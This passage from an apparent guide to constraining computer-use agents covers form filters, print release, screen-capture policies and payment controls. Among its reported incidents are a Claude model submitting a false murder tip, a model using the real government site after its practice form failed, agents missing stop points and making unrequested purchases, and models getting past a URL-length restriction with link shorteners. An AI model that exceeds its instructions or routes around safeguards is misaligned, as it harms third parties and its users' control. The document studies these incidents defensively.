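The user can set Facebook's audience for new posts to "Only me" and widen it after reading what the agent wrote. The agent can also change this setting, so it only discourages public posts. Some services for managing business accounts, such as Buffer, sell an approval step, in which one team member writes posts and another releases them. Such a service restricts the agent only if the agent has no other access to the account.

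Otherwise the user has to rely on the harness to pause the agent before it clicks Post, and neither the classifier Zheng and colleagues trained nor the people in Yan's study judged such actions reliably. Most people with a personal account will find it simplest to have the agent write the text in a separate document and then paste it in themselves.

### Forms that anyone can submit

A police tip line or a records request page often accepts submissions from anyone. This is deliberate, since a witness may not want to create an account, but without accounts an administrator has no user permissions to restrict. The agent's operator can still limit what the agent's machine sends, and the organisation that owns the form can check what it receives.

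In September 2026, Anthropic told Virginia's education department that Claude agents had sent it three requests under the state's freedom of information law. The department had fulfilled none of them, according to WVTF's *Anthropic AI agents submitted records requests to Virginia’s education department* (2026). The department asks for photo identification when it can't verify who is making a request, and plans to require it from everyone.

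Requiring identification protects the records, since the department releases nothing until it knows who is asking. It doesn't stop an agent from submitting the form, and staff still have to deal with the request. Aaron Martin, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, told WVTF that overly strict checks could also discourage people from asking for public records. Such checks are even less suitable for a tip line, because some witnesses would not come forward if they had to give their names.

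### The false homicide tip

At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a website that collects information for the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model ended the tip by asking to be contacted, but it left the optional name and contact fields blank.

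Anthropic had set Claude to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. According to the company's summary, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and any "destructive" submission, but did not ban submitting forms in general.

The model broke at most one rule on that list. It hadn't logged in, and leaving the name blank fits the ban on personal data. The model had to judge for itself whether a false tip counts as "destructive", and Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. Anthropic thinks it was producing sample content for the exercise, not trying to deceive anyone. The model's intent matters for training the next model, but an investigator would have received the same false lead either way.

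A spam filter caught the tip, and it never reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center, which vets such information. Officials did not explain why the filter flagged it, so it is unclear whether the filter would catch the next one, especially if an agent filled in a plausible name and phone number. A stricter filter could also block real tips, since a vague, anonymous message sent late at night could come from a frightened witness.

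Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and notified the police on 7 October. In statements quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, police called the delay "unacceptable" and said that Anthropic had ended the testing process and added a validation step for future tests.

Most of the delay came from how Anthropic searched its records. It began reviewing transcripts in July with cybersecurity tests and only later added tests with deliberate internet access, according to a passage quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). With a simple log of every form that left the test machines, Anthropic could have found the tip the next morning. The log would not have prevented the tip, but if the spam filter had missed it, investigators might have lost a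 day instead of up to 11 weeks.

### Government forms and visa applications

The tip was one of several form submissions that Anthropic disclosed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists the submission of sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour. The company withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, and judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. News reports and government statements supply some of the missing details:

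| Case | Model | What the model was supposed to do | What it submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police tip | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Invent and perform example tasks | One false tip |
| Practice form | An unreleased research model | Fill in a practice copy of a government form | The real form, several times |
| Missed stop | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Stop before the final submission | Forms, several times |
| Visa applications | Not named | Not disclosed | 20 incomplete applications |
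| Virginia records requests | Not named | Not disclosed | Three requests |

In the practice-form case, the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. The model then found the real government website and submitted the form there. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* adds that this happened several times in the same evaluation.

Haiku 4.5 made a different error when it missed the stop. It had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it expected another confirmation page after the button it pressed, and there wasn't one. An instruction to stop at the last step works only if the model can recognise that step, which is hard on an unfamiliar form. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, seems to describe the same case, in which a model sent forms to an undisclosed government website.

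The State Department made the visa applications public when it said that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 incomplete nonimmigrant visa applications on the department's website. The department processed none of them. This incident is clearly separate from the police tip, which went to a different website. It is less clear whether it is the same as the practice-form case or the missed stop.

PJ Media, an opinion outlet, connects the visa applications to the practice form but acknowledges that Anthropic did not name the agency in that case. The link is plausible, since both involve a model repeatedly submitting a real government form during a test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model behind the visa applications was not the one that sent the police tip. If so, the visa model wasn't Haiku 4.5, which would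 rule out the missed stop. But the article gives no source for this, and neither Anthropic nor the State Department appears to have confirmed the connection.

Reports also disagree about when the applications were submitted. PJ Media dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. EconoTimes and HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* date one to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026. In both versions, months separate the first application from the last, which would be unusual for a single evaluation. If the August 2026 date is right, the model submitted most of the applications after Anthropic had started its review in July.

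### Cutting off the internet

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had already done so for cybersecurity and some other high-risk tests. In the statement HuffPost quotes, the company says the wider restriction will last until it has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring reliably detect such behaviour.

If the agent's machine has no route to the internet, the agent can't submit anything to an outside website, whatever it tries. But someone has to make sure the route is closed. In the incidents Anthropic reported in July, a mistake in an outside evaluator's set-up had left the internet open, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no access.

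Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out stricter rules for cybersecurity tests. By default, the test environment may connect only to the service that runs the model, and evaluators should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for ways out under close supervision, preferably inside a second isolated environment. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, so engineers have to open each connection deliberately.

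Cutting off an agent's internet access suits testing better than everyday errands. The agent can still sort local files or work on a test site, but it can't book a table or look up today's train times.

A replica of a website restores some of what the agent loses. The agent can practise on a copy of a visa form and submit it as often as it likes, because the copy discards the answers. But somebody has to build each copy and update it when the real site changes, and a copy has no real appointments to book. The practice-form case also shows that a replica doesn't contain the model by itself, since the model could still reach the real site when the copy failed. If the evaluators had combined the replica with a closed network, the model would have got an error page.

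In its August guidance, Anthropic tells evaluators to check that a test is solvable in principle, because agents often look for another way when a target is offline. The advice is about cybersecurity tests, but it also applies to a practice form that doesn't load.

### Filtering what leaves the browser

A less drastic control lets the agent read the live internet but blocks outgoing form data. Browsers usually use GET requests to fetch pages and POST requests to send data, such as a completed form. A filter that allows only GET requests would block most contact forms, job applications and tip lines, even if the model misclassified the final button as an intermediate one. It would probably have stopped the Philadelphia tip, assuming the form used POST, as most do.

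The filter has to run in the browser or in a program that can decrypt the browser's traffic, because encryption hides the request method from anything else between the browser and the website. It should also block WebSockets, which stay open and let a page send data without making a new request each time.

| Control | What it stops | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet | Every submission to an outside site | All live browsing |
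| Replica with no live internet | The same, while the agent can still practise | Current information, real bookings and any site nobody has copied |
| Live internet with only GET allowed | Most form submissions | Most logins, many shopping carts, some searches and pages that load their content through POST |

Blocking POST requests considerably disrupts ordinary browsing. An agent could still read most news sites and reference works, but many web applications use POST even to display information, so some pages would load with content missing. An operator can make exceptions for particular sites, but each exception also lets the agent submit forms on that site, unless the filter can distinguish form submissions from other POST requests.

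Holding POST requests for approval would break less. The harness could show the user the request's destination and data, and release it if the user agrees. The user would soon face approval fatigue on a site that sends a POST request for every search. The method is more practical for an agent that mostly reads and occasionally fills in a form.

GET requests can also have effects. A form can put its answers in the web address, as search boxes often do, and send them to the server in a GET request. The standard that governs web traffic says a GET request should only retrieve information, but a site's programmers can ignore this. Many let a link trigger an action because it is convenient. For example, clicking a link in an email normally sends a GET request, so a "Confirm your subscription" link can work in one click. If the link instead opened a page with a separate confirmation button, some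 people who clicked the link would never press the button.

Programs that open links automatically caused unintended actions long before computer-use agents existed. In 2005, Google released Web Accelerator, which fetched the links on a page in advance so that they would load faster. Some web applications used ordinary links for deletion, so the accelerator deleted users' data when it fetched those links. Email security scanners later unsubscribed people by opening unsubscribe links, which is why a 2017 email standard uses POST requests for one-click unsubscribing.

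Filters on web addresses have limits too. Anthropic restricts the length of the addresses that some of Claude's page-fetching tools accept, partly to block injection attacks. Several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, got around the restriction with free link-shortening services, according to Search Engine Journal. The restriction therefore only discouraged long addresses. An allowlist that excluded those services would have blocked this workaround, but it would also have confined the agent to sites chosen in advance.

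An agent that only needs to read unfamiliar websites can use a GET-only filter in a browser profile where the user has never logged in. A deletion link normally does nothing without the user's session, so a stray page request can do much less harm. Links that carry their own authorisation, such as confirmation and unsubscribe links in emails, would still work, so the agent should not have access to the user's mail in the same session.

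## Printing and screen sharing

An agent can still print a document or share the screen in a meeting when form submissions are blocked. Both actions pass through the device the agent works on, so the device's owner can often control them there, regardless of the model's output.

Google's policy categories (as of September 2026), OpenAI's confirmation levels (June) and the lists for Claude in Chrome (August) don't mention printing or screen sharing. Some broader entries might apply to a shared screen, such as OpenAI's rule on changing who can access data. Google's sample instruction also tells the model to ask before clicking "Share", the button label in many meeting programs. Printing is harder to fit under any of these rules because a printout has no named recipient.

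The vendors' guides also don't report any test in which an agent prints a document or uses a screen-sharing dialog. Until someone runs one, any judgement of how well a safeguard works against an agent has to be based on the design of the printers, browsers and operating systems.

### From the print dialog to paper

Suppose an agent has to print a two-page letter about an employee's salary. It opens the print dialog and chooses a printer, the pages and the number of copies. Nothing has left the computer yet. The click on Print is the commit point. The computer then converts the letter into print data and adds it to a queue, which sends each waiting job to the printer in turn. The printer stores part of the job in its own memory and starts printing.

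The agent or the user can delete a print job while it waits in the queue. Once printing has begun, cancelling usually stops only the pages that the printer hasn't yet received. A reply in *page-limit not working*, a 2010 thread on the CUPS mailing list, warns of a similar problem with page limits, because data already in a buffer can let extra pages print after the limit takes effect. CUPS is the printing system in macOS and most versions of Linux.

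Users have the most time to cancel print jobs that mainly waste paper. On a printer that produces 30 pages a minute, a 200-page report takes almost seven minutes, so a user who cancels after one minute can save up to 170 pages. A two-page salary letter prints in four seconds, which leaves little time to cancel. If the agent chose a printer in another department, anyone passing can read the letter before the user gets there.

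If the agent chooses "Save as PDF" instead of a printer, clicking Print only creates a file, which the agent can delete and nobody else sees unless the folder is shared. A checker that looks only for a Print button would raise a false alarm here, so it should also read which printer the agent has selected. This check can still be wrong, because some entries in the printer list are fax services.

Some print jobs don't go through a dialog. An agent with command-line access can print by typing a command, and some businesses set their browsers to print without asking. Permissions granted program by program don't control printing separately. OpenAI's coding agent Codex asks before it uses each Mac program, but permission to use a word processor presumably includes its Print command.

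### Limits on printing

| Control | Effect on printing | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine that can't reach a printer | Stops it | Nothing, but the user has to print the agent's files |
| Browser policy | Stops it from that browser | Printing from other programs |
| Page quota | Caps the number of pages | A short confidential document |
| Release at the printer | Gates every job | A person who releases a job without looking |

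Google and OpenAI both advise developers to run agents in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, or in a similar isolated environment. Their guides don't mention printers, but an agent can't print from a machine that has no printer installed and can't reach one over the network. The owner has to check both conditions, because virtual machine software can share the real computer's printers with the virtual one, and many office printers broadcast their availability on the network. With this setup, the user prints the finished file, which takes a few seconds and gives them a chance to read it.

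An administrator can set a policy that turns off printing in Microsoft Edge. According to Microsoft's *Enable printing*, the policy covers the browser's menu, extensions and scripts on web pages, but not some plug-ins that have their own print command. An agent with access to other programs could still download the document and print it from one of them.

Print quotas work at the queue, so they apply whether the agent prints by typing a command or by clicking. CUPS's *Printer Accounting Basics* explains how an administrator can limit the pages or kilobytes each user sends to a printer over a set period, such as 100 pages a week. Once a user reaches the limit, CUPS refuses the job with an error, according to KDE. A quota would contain an agent stuck in a loop printing the same report, but the two-page salary letter could still print.

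All users of a printer have the same limit, so a stricter one for the agent would need a separate queue. Administrators should also test the quota before relying on it. CUPS enforces a quota only if they set both a period and a limit. Even then it may fail: in the 2010 exchange, someone who had set a limit of five pages per five minutes still printed a 16-page job. A simpler option is to run the agent under its own account and add that account to the printer's list of denied users.

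Holding print jobs for release at the printer suits agents best. In Microsoft's Universal Print, an administrator can have each job held until the user scans a QR code on the printer with a phone. This moves the commit point from the agent's click to the user's scan, and the user can cancel the job while it waits. The scan takes little extra effort, since somebody has to fetch the paper anyway. According to heise online's *Microsoft's new Pull Print*, a newer version lets the user collect the job from any registered printer, so it matters less if the agent picks one in the wrong building.

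Other systems use a PIN. Ohio University's *Using Secure Print on Windows machines* tells users to choose a five-digit code in the print dialog, and the computer saves the last code used. An agent might therefore have access to the code, but someone still has to enter it at the printer.

Some release systems don't require anyone to be at the printer. *Mobile Print Release*, from the British University in Dubai, describes a web page where a logged-in user can release held jobs. An agent logged in to that page could presumably release its own jobs. The university's *Secure print release* describes jobs that wait for a chosen person's approval, such as a teacher's for an expensive colour printer. This approval step blocks unapproved jobs wherever the approver is, provided the agent can't use the approver's account.

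The person at the printer may not check the jobs closely before releasing them. Ohio University's system lets users release several jobs at once, and BUiD's page lists each job's name, cost and number of pages. A user would probably notice an unexpected 200-page job in that list, but not a wrong price in a two-page quotation. The wrong price does less harm on paper than in an email, because the user is holding the only copy and can throw it away.

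### When a web page asks for the screen

A meeting that runs in the browser captures the screen through a standard function called getDisplayMedia. W3C's *Screen Capture* (2026), a draft from the main standards body for the web, sets out what the browser must do when a page calls it:

1. *Check for a user gesture.* The call fails unless someone has just interacted with the page, for example by clicking, and the page is in focus.
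2. *Show a picker.* The user chooses a whole screen, a window or a browser tab. The page can state a preference but can't restrict the choice.
3. *Start the capture.* The page receives live video of the chosen source and can't switch to another unless the user allows it.

The draft lets a browser store a "no" but not a "yes", so the browser has to show the picker before every capture. This rules out a standing permission like the one that let Muse give out Robb's address. The draft also advises browsers to display a prominent indicator during the capture and offer a way to stop it.

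These rules protect users from web pages, on the assumption that a person is clicking. An agent's click on "Share screen" should pass the gesture check, since browser automation tools and operating systems deliver it as ordinary input. The picker is a bigger obstacle because it is part of the browser and outside the page.

### Which agents can operate the picker

An agent confined to a web page can ask to share the screen, but it can't click the browser's picker, so a person has to choose what to share. Google's sample harness, for example, uses the automation tool Playwright to click at positions inside the page. Under the draft standard, the request waits indefinitely if nobody answers the picker. Some browsers have a testing mode that selects a source automatically, and a developer who uses it can remove this protection by accident.

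An agent that controls the whole desktop can probably operate the picker. In Google's desktop mode, the agent clicks through the operating system, so it can click wherever the user could, including on "Entire screen" and then "Share". The draft standard doesn't require the browser to distinguish such clicks from the user's.

Two commercial products restrict their desktop agents further. Anthropic's *Desktop application* describes fixed levels of control for Claude: it can only look at browsers and trading platforms, can click but not type in terminals and programming tools, and has full control of everything else the user approves. The table combines those rules with OpenAI's and Google's, and its last column is inferred from the designs:

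| Agent | Where it can click | Can it start a screen share? |
|---|---|---|
| Browser agent using Playwright | Inside the page | It can ask, but can't answer the picker |
| Claude controlling the desktop | Approved programs other than browsers | Not through a browser's picker, but probably in a separate meeting program such as Zoom |
| Codex on a Mac | Approved programs, but not security and privacy prompts | Unclear in a browser, probably yes in a meeting program |
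| Agent in Google's desktop mode | Anywhere on the screen | Probably yes |

OpenAI doesn't say whether a browser's screen-sharing picker counts as a privacy prompt, so it's unclear whether its rule for Codex covers the picker. OpenAI's June guide for developers is more permissive than the Codex rule because it lets approval in the user's original request cover browser permission prompts.

Claude can still act in the user's browser through Claude in Chrome, but that extension works on web pages, so it shouldn't be able to reach the picker. Anthropic's help article *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* warns that clicking a link in an approved email program can open Chrome even if the user hasn't approved Chrome. A meeting link could presumably open a meeting program the same way, though the agent would still need to start sharing the screen.

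### The recording permission on a Mac

macOS adds its own check by letting users turn screen recording on or off for each program, according to Apple's *Control access to screen and system audio recording on Mac*. According to EUSD's *Managing macOS Screen Recording Permissions*, the first attempt to share from Chrome or Zoom brings up a prompt, and the user has to turn on the permission and restart the program. If the user has shared from Zoom before, the permission is probably still on and won't stop an agent from sharing there.

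Codex and Claude need the recording permission to see the screen and the Accessibility permission to click and type. macOS has a separate recording switch for each program, so the user can leave recording on for the agent and turn it off for Zoom, which should stop Zoom from sharing the screen.

This works only if the agent can't turn the permission back on. Codex can't approve privacy prompts or authenticate as an administrator. Claude can operate System Settings if the user approves it after an extra warning. In the desktop app, the user can add System Settings to a list of denied programs, but Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* says the command-line version doesn't have such a list yet. On Windows, Claude's set-up asks for neither permission, so users probably have to rely on other controls.

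### Meeting hosts and administrators

Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet let a host restrict who can share their screen. The meeting service enforces the restriction, but an agent that uses the host's account may be able to change the setting. It is safer for the agent to join under its own account, as a participant without sharing rights.

An administrator can also block capture in the browser. When the policy in Microsoft's *Allow or deny screen capture* is disabled, web pages in Edge can't capture the screen unless the administrator has listed their sites. Screens, windows and tabs have separate lists, so a company could let its meeting site capture tabs and block all other capture, which would still allow most presentations. Tenable's *4.12 Ensure 'Allow or deny screen capture' is set to 'Disabled'* describes an equivalent policy for Chrome.

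A browser policy doesn't affect Zoom's desktop program, which the administrator would have to remove or restrict separately. Browser policies set for a company's users also don't apply when someone signs in with a personal Gmail account, according to Google's *Set Chrome policies for users or browsers*. Policies set for an enrolled browser apply whoever signs in, so they are the better choice for a machine that an agent uses. On Chromebooks, administrators can restrict printing and screen sharing through the operating system, according to Google's *Set ChromeOS data controls*.

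### What viewers have already seen

Stopping a share cuts off the video, but viewers remember what they saw, and someone may have recorded the meeting. W3C's draft notes that people, unlike machines, find it hard to take in content that appears only briefly. If a spreadsheet is visible for five seconds, about one step for an agent, it appears in 150 frames of a recording made at 30 frames a second.

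An agent can also expose information without starting a share. Suppose the user is already sharing the whole screen in a meeting when the agent, working on a background task, opens a salary letter. Everyone in the meeting can now read it. The commit point was the double-click that opened the letter, which a checker would normally treat as harmless. The screen-sharing picker doesn't prevent this, because the user approved sharing the screen before the letter was on it.

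Claude hides the user's other windows while it works and restores them when it finishes, which could cause a similar leak. If the whole screen is still being shared, viewers would presumably see the restored windows. Users can turn off the restoring in the desktop app, but not in the command-line version.

Sharing a single window keeps other windows and most notifications out of view. W3C's draft strongly recommends that browsers steer users away from sharing a whole monitor. A window that contains only the slides is safest. A browser tab is riskier if the agent can use it, because viewers will see any page the agent opens there. It also helps to check the audio setting, since some browsers offer to share sound from the entire system along with one window.

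If the agent has to present several programs, it can present them from a virtual machine that contains only the files for the meeting. Sharing that machine's whole screen then can't show the user's email, as long as the screen is captured inside the virtual machine. But some virtual desktop products hand video meetings over to the real computer to improve performance. *Configurable Screen Capture Enterprise Policies* (alcooper, 2021), a design note for Chrome's underlying software, warns that this can expose windows the virtual desktop should not be able to reach. It proposes letting administrators restrict what the sharing picker offers.

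## Purchases and spending credits

A purchase is easier to stop than sharing the wrong window in a meeting, which nobody outside the meeting can prevent. Money moves only if a shop and a card issuer (usually the buyer's bank) both accept the order, so either can stop it, however the agent placed it. But they mostly check whether the payment is valid, and they have little way of knowing whether the buyer wanted the goods.

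### From basket to settlement

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a pair of running shoes in size 42 for $45. The order passes through six stages:

| Stage | What happens | Who can still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Basket | The agent picks the shoes | The agent, the harness or the user |
| Checkout | The agent enters the address and card, and the page shows the total | The same, and a shop that turns agents away |
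| Order | The agent clicks Place Order | The harness, if it holds the click |
| Authorisation | The shop asks the issuer to reserve $45 | The issuer, and the buyer if the bank asks for approval |
| Dispatch | The shop checks for fraud, packs the shoes and collects the money | The shop, sometimes at the buyer's request |
| Settlement | The issuer pays the shop's bank | Nobody, although the buyer can return the shoes or dispute the charge |

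Clicking Place Order is the commit point. The card issuer then approves or declines the charge, so a card limit can stop a purchase even after the model, the harness and the user have all missed the mistake. If the issuer approves the charge, it only reserves the money at first. Many shops collect the money when they ship, so a buyer who cancels before then may never pay. This recovery window may last a day for shoes, but a download usually has none.

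Some sellers don't let agents make purchases. Small's *United Is Banning AI Agents From Booking Flights* (2026) reports that the airline decided in November to bar agents from completing bookings, although they may still browse its site and compare fares. O'Connell's *United is the first airline to ban bookings from Meta's AI agent* reports that the airline's reasons included "unintended purchases, account changes, or use of MileagePlus miles". Amazon has blocked Muse, the Meta agent that arranged the keyboard sale. Reports disagree about Delta. Small writes that it has signalled it will accept agents' bookings in some circumstances, while Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) lists it among the companies that ban them.

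A shop can enforce a ban on agents only if it recognises them. Some agents sign their requests with a method called Web Bot Auth, which lets a shop's firewall identify them. An agent that works in the user's own browser and doesn't identify itself may look much like the user, so the ban isn't a reliable safeguard.

### Saved cards and one-click ordering

If the shop has no card on file, the agent needs a card number, an expiry date and a security code. If it can't find them, it can't pay by card until the user enters them, which gives the user a chance to look at the order. A saved card removes this step.

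One-click ordering removes the review page, so clicking "Buy now" on the product page places the order. That button is often right beside "Add to basket". An automatic check then has to evaluate the click without the delivery charge or the final total, and a confirmation prompt may not be able to show them either.

In early 2025 a Washington Post columnist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby. In under ten minutes it bought a dozen and paid for delivery, according to the columnist's article *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* reports that the order cost $31.43 and that the user had asked only for a price comparison. BGR's *AI Agents Like ChatGPT Will Soon Shop For You*, however, described Operator as leaving the user to enter the payment details. Leaving that step to the user is a safeguard only if the agent can't access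 a card that the user has already entered somewhere.

Some shopping tools need no click at the time of purchase. For KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*, journalists tested an Amazon tool that tracks a product's price and buys the product once the price falls far enough. Because the user's permission stands, the tool can still buy the product if the price drops three weeks later, even if the user has already found one elsewhere.

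### Limits on the card or account

Four limits work on the payment instead of the click:

| Limit | Effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No stored payment method | Stops card payments | Invoices, store credit and loyalty points |
| Prepaid balance | Stops spending above the balance | Any mistake the balance can cover |
| Virtual card with a cap and a fixed shop | Stops larger orders and orders elsewhere | The wrong item from that shop |
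| Bank approval on a separate device | Gates payments for which the bank asks | Payments the bank lets through without asking |

A virtual card is an extra card number that draws on the user's real account but has its own limits. Suppose the user gives the agent one that works only at one shoe shop and has a total cap of $60. If the agent orders ten pairs instead of one, the shop requests $450 and the issuer declines. The issuer also declines orders from any other shop. But if the agent orders one pair in the wrong size, the issuer approves the $45, because it normally receives the shop's name and the amount but not the shoe size.

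A cap below $60 would not stop the agent from buying the wrong size, and it might block the right order once the shop adds $5 for delivery. The $60 cap limits the loss only if it applies to total spending. If it applies to each payment separately, an agent stuck in a loop could spend $450 by buying the same $45 shoes ten times.

Restricting a payment card to one shop limits the agent more at a shoe shop than at a large marketplace, where it could buy almost anything. A spending cap is harder to set for hotels and supermarkets, because they may reserve more than the advertised price to cover extras or substitutions.

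These limits work only if the agent has no other way to pay. If the user's main card is saved in the same shop account, the agent can switch to it when its virtual card is declined. It may treat the decline as a technical problem to solve. The user should therefore remove the main card from the shop account or give the agent a separate account.

Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* recommends giving the agent a separate bank account with a limited balance. The balance caps spending only if the user turns off overdrafts and automatic transfers from savings.

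NatWest and Bank of America have warned about agents that type card details directly into websites, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers*. A card number that works at only one shop is of little use to a fraudulent site. The banks also worry that an agent may steer the buyer to a payment method with weaker protection. Money sent by bank transfer, for example, is usually much harder to recover than a credit card payment.

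### Approval on a separate device

For some online payments, the bank sends a request to the buyer's phone and declines the payment unless the buyer approves it. The bank enforces this check, outside both the agent and the shop. European rules require such checks for many card payments and tie the approval to a particular amount and payee. But the rules allow exceptions, including for many payments under €30, and American banks ask for approval less often, so a user can't count on a prompt for every $45 order.

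The agent must also be unable to give the approval itself. Some banks send a code by text message, and many people have their messages copied to their computer, where a desktop agent could read the code and type it in. Approval in a banking app on the phone avoids this, unless the user has mirrored the phone's screen to the computer.

OpenAI added a similar gate of its own on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet. Its personal agents, called dots, use it to pay. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) describes the sequence:

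1. The user adds a card once.
2. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card.
3. The user approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check.
4. The card network issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
5. The agent pays with the token in the shop's ordinary checkout, and the charge appears on the real card.

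The network issues the number only after the user approves, so until then the agent has nothing from the wallet to enter at checkout. This is a much better design than asking the user in the chat. But the wallet can't control cards the user has saved at a shop, and dots could presumably still use one in a logged-in account.

The user also has to read what they approve. In Yan's study, many participants approved a $25 lounge pass that their task didn't require. A face scan confirms who approved the order, but not that they checked details such as the shoe size.

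At launch, ChatGPT Wallet was available only to some US subscribers on the Pro plan. OpenAI intends to add spending limits and let users approve purchases in advance, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. Advance approval would reduce the number of prompts, but the user would no longer see the final order for those purchases before the agent pays.

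### Signed authorisations

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, tries to prove to the shop and the payment companies that the user authorised a particular order. It relies on digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone changes the signed text. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the rules, and AP2's *Flow Examples* illustrates them. When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

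1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed checkout with the contents and price.
2. The agent passes the details to a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls, with no language model involved. The user reviews the order there and approves it.
3. The trusted surface signs two authorisations, called mandates: one for the shop and one for the payment companies. Both contain a hash, a short fingerprint of the shop's checkout.
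4. The company that holds the card details verifies the payment mandate and issues a token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with the current basket and requests payment.
6. The shop's payment processor verifies that the token belongs to this checkout. The shop and the processor then return signed receipts.

AP2 limits an approval to what the user saw. If the agent swaps the shoes for another pair after the user has approved, the fingerprint no longer matches and the shop must reject the order.

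The user can also leave before the agent has found anything to buy, after signing an "open" mandate with conditions such as a maximum price. The mandate names the agent's key and should expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent finds a suitable product, it signs the final order itself, and the shop and the payment companies check whether the order meets the user's conditions. If the shop can't tell whether the order meets a condition, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the order.

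An open mandate for "up to $60 at this shop" would allow the agent to buy the wrong shoes, as the virtual card does, because they also cost $45. AP2 can prevent this if the user's conditions include the size and the shop's checkout lists it in a form that code can compare. However, the agent drafts the conditions. If it misread the size at the start, the wrong shoes will match the conditions and pass the shop's check unless the user notices the error on the trusted surface.

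In one variant of AP2, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key instead of the user's. This weakens the protection because the shop has to trust that company to have asked the user. Under AP2, agents also should not use an open mandate for a second order unless the first has failed, but the checks listed for shops and payment companies don't include counting earlier uses. Unless a shop or payment company counts them anyway, this rule only discourages a second $45 purchase.

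AP2 gives an agent a safer way to pay but does not bind one that clicks through an ordinary checkout. A shop that hasn't adopted the protocol doesn't ask for a mandate, and one that has may still accept card numbers typed into its website. To make the mandate compulsory, the user would have to remove every other payment method the agent can access.

Other payment schemes for agents, from the card networks and from OpenAI, rest on similar ideas:

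| Scheme | Announced | Limit on the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard Agent Pay | 2025 | Registered agents, substitute card numbers, and purchase limits and categories that the user sets |
| Instant Checkout in ChatGPT | September 2025 | Tokens for a specific amount and shop |
| Visa payments in ChatGPT | June 2026 | Spending limits, approval steps and approved shops |

The Instant Checkout tokens described in The Mobile Indian's *OpenAI Announces Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, Parental Controls Also Debut* come closest to the $60 card, with a limit that fits each order exactly. Fortune (2026) reports the Visa limits. Visa also requires companies that offer agent payments to register, authenticate the user's instruction and enforce limits that match it, according to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. But a developer who connects a model to a browser with a saved card may not be part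 of any such scheme.

These approaches may converge. According to the unofficial site agentpaymentsprotocol.eu (2026), AP2 now belongs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards, and two of the alliance's working groups are developing common standards from AP2 and Mastercard's framework.

### Credits that need no checkout

Many online services sell credits in advance and deduct them as the customer uses the service. The customer checks out once, and after that each click on a button such as Generate spends credits without involving a card issuer or bank.

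Suppose an agent makes illustrations on a site that charges 20 credits per image. A balance of 500 credits pays for

500 / 20 = 25 clicks.

If the agent rejects an image, it can click Generate again, but the site will usually keep the credits for the first one. An automatic check may not stop these clicks. Google's financial category, for example, covers payments and shop checkouts, and a Generate button looks like neither. Asking the user before every click would mean 25 prompts to use up one balance. A more practical approach is for the user to approve ten images at once and the harness to count them, but the harness then has to recognise the button and detect when a high-resolution image costs more.

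The credit balance is a hard cap on spending. If 500 credits cost $10 and each click uses 20 credits, an agent that clicks once a minute runs out in 25 minutes, and the user loses $10 at most. Automatic top-up removes this cap. If the site buys another 500 credits whenever the balance runs out, and the agent keeps clicking for eight hours overnight, its 480 clicks use 9,600 credits. That requires 19 top-ups, which cost the user another $190.

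A budget alert doesn't prevent this. If the user has set an alert at $50, the site sends it after the fifth top-up, a little over two hours into the night. The other 14 top-ups go through while the user is asleep. With a hard cap of $50, the site would have refused the sixth top-up. The word "budget" on a settings page can mean either, so the user should check whether the service stops spending at the limit or only sends a message.

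Turning off automatic top-up is the easiest fix, provided the agent can't turn it back on. An agent that runs out of credits halfway through a task may open the billing page to get more. Services for teams often restrict billing to administrators, in which case an agent with an ordinary member's login can spend the balance but can't add to it.

A virtual card also limits top-ups, because the issuer declines any that exceed the card's cap. This works less well for services that bill after use, as many cloud computing services do. The issuer can decline the charge at the end of the month, but the agent has already used the service and the customer still owes the money.

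Card limits don't apply to a fare that an agent books with airline miles, or to purchases it makes with store credit. The airline could ask for the account password again before it deducts miles, but a browser that has saved the password may fill it in for the agent.

### What the vendors' rules say

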